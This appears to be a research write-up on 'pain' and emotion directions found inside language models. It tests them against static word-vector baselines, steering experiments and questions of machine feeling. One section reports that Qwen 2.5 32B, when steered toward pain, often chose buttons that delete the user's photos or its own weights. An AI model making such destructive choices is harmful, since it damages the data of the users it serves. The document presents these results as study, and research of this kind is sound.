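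On held-out sentences, the AUC was between 0.91 and 1.00 in all 25 models. Base and tuned models did about equally well, as did the smallest and largest models. Tagliabue and colleagues concluded that the direction emerges in pretraining. It responds to more than injury, since sentences about painless injuries scored well below the pain sentences, though above the other controls.

### How the baseline separates pain from fear

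High accuracy doesn't show that the direction is specific to pain, because a direction for general unpleasantness could also separate many of these sentences. The original evidence for specificity was a cosine similarity of only 0.12 between the pain and fear directions. In a revision, Tagliabue and colleagues showed that this figure depends on the baseline, which the analyst chooses.

An invented example with two dimensions, unpleasantness and hurt, shows why. Neutral sentences have activations of (0, 0), frightening ones (4, 0) and painful ones (4, 3), and these stay the same throughout. Measured from the neutral sentences, the pain direction is (4, 3) and the fear direction is (4, 0), so their cosine similarity is 0.8. If pain is instead measured from the average of the neutral and frightening sentences, (2, 0), its direction becomes (2, 3) and its similarity to fear falls to 0.55. These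 two control groups differ only in unpleasantness, so removing that dimension from the pain direction leaves (0, 3) and a similarity of 0.

Measuring both directions from neutral sentences raised the similarity between pain and fear from 0.12 to 0.58. With anger and disgust, it rose from 0.21 to 0.77. Pain therefore shares much with other unpleasant states in these models. The part of the pain direction that remains after subtracting the controls is also real, but the original method removed most of the overlap before measuring it.

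### The same tests on word vectors

Barenholtz repeated the test with the averaged static word vectors he had used for places and dates. They separated pain from the controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88. An independent review had reached at most 0.73 with simpler measures of wording, such as keywords. The word vectors also reproduced the effect of the baseline on the similarity between pain and fear:

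| Representation | Original recipe | Both from neutral sentences | Both from all controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, average | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| GloVe | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Word2Vec | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| fastText | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.03 |

Neither the large overlap nor the small remainder is therefore evidence of anything beyond word associations.

Barenholtz could not use Claude's emotion stories because Sofroniew and colleagues had not released them. He instead used 709 stories about 12 emotions from an independent replication, which a small Qwen model wrote from the same prompt. On new topics, static vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. Classification with these vectors was correct 41% to 51% of the time across the twelve emotions, compared with 8% for random guessing. Barenholtz did not run a language model on these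 stories, so the results don't show how much better one would do.

Banning an emotion's name from a story doesn't remove the words that usually accompany it. A story about desperation may mention an arrest, a lost job and a wife leaving, all of which occur near "desperate" in ordinary text. Barenholtz built directions from the emotion names alone, and these reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80. In a separate set of Reddit comments, excluding every comment with an emotion word or synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

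### What static vectors fail to match

Hollowell also built emotion vectors from the Gemma models' input embeddings, and these static vectors captured valence much better than arousal. Their main components correlated with valence at 0.48 to 0.51, but their correlations with arousal were only 0.13 to 0.18 and not statistically significant. The models' later layers must add most of the match with arousal.

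Pain shows a similar gap between static word vectors and language models. Static vectors separated pain from intense positive experiences with an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.71, while the direction from every language model separated the two. The pain direction's similarity to sadness was 0.38 in language models and 0.10 to 0.19 in static vectors. Averaged word vectors can't explain the response to a dangerous dose of Tylenol, because almost every word stays the same when the dose changes.

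Tagliabue and colleagues later ran their own static baseline, crediting Barenholtz with the idea, and obtained almost the same AUC. They then applied the baseline to 420 conversations. In some, the user insults, threatens or manipulates the model, and in others describes their own suffering. In language models, the pain score was 1.03 standard deviations higher for harm to the model than for the user's suffering. In four sets of static vectors, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30.

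Part of this gap comes from the content, because the two groups of conversations describe different kinds of harm. To control for this, the researchers rewrote some insults so that users aimed them at themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". This reduced the pain score's rise above neutral conversations by about half. The direction therefore depends partly on who is being insulted, which has little effect on an average of word vectors.

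The gap appeared in all 25 models, including the 11 base models, which read the conversations as plain transcripts. Base models have no assistant character from post-training, so their gap could come from learning how people respond to attacks in human dialogue. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their results whether the direction represents the network's pain, the assistant's or that of whoever speaks next.

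### Steering towards pain

A static embedding produces no text and makes no choices, so it has no behaviour to steer. This baseline therefore cannot test steering results. Steering can show that a model uses a direction, but the model could still have learned that direction from word associations.

Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction while models continued neutral sentences, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. As they increased the strength, both base and tuned models first expressed vague discomfort, then worthlessness and failure, and finally produced nonsense. Post-training affected the wording, with "pain" and "hurt" appearing in 9.9% of the tuned models' outputs but only 0.8% of the base models'.

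They also made models choose between two buttons. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 32B chose the destructive one when steered in different directions:

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

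The pain direction clearly affects these choices, but the model did not behave as if it wanted relief. When one button was described as relieving its pain with no downside and the other as doing nothing, the model chose relief 56% of the time with steering and 86% without. In another test, the steered model often named the harmful button as both the better and the worse one to press, so its choices can't be read as a preference for harm. The effect also depended on a narrow range of steering strengths, and at half the strength most choices stayed close to normal.

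### Representation and feeling

A model can represent pain without feeling it. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that emotion concepts produce, and do not claim that Claude feels anything. Anthropic compares the model to an actor whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that the strongest evidence is for emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions. Tagliabue and colleagues say they have not shown that any model consciously experiences the pain direction. They add that steering might only make a model play a character in pain.

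Asking the models doesn't settle the matter. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected the pain direction into models and compared their answers with the ones they gave under random directions and a sham intervention. The models did not report the injected state. What a model says about its feelings also depends heavily on its training. Before the button experiment, Qwen 2.5 32B denied having feelings in response to all eight questions about its own state. After Tagliabue and colleagues fine-tuned it to stop these denials, none of its eight replies contained one.
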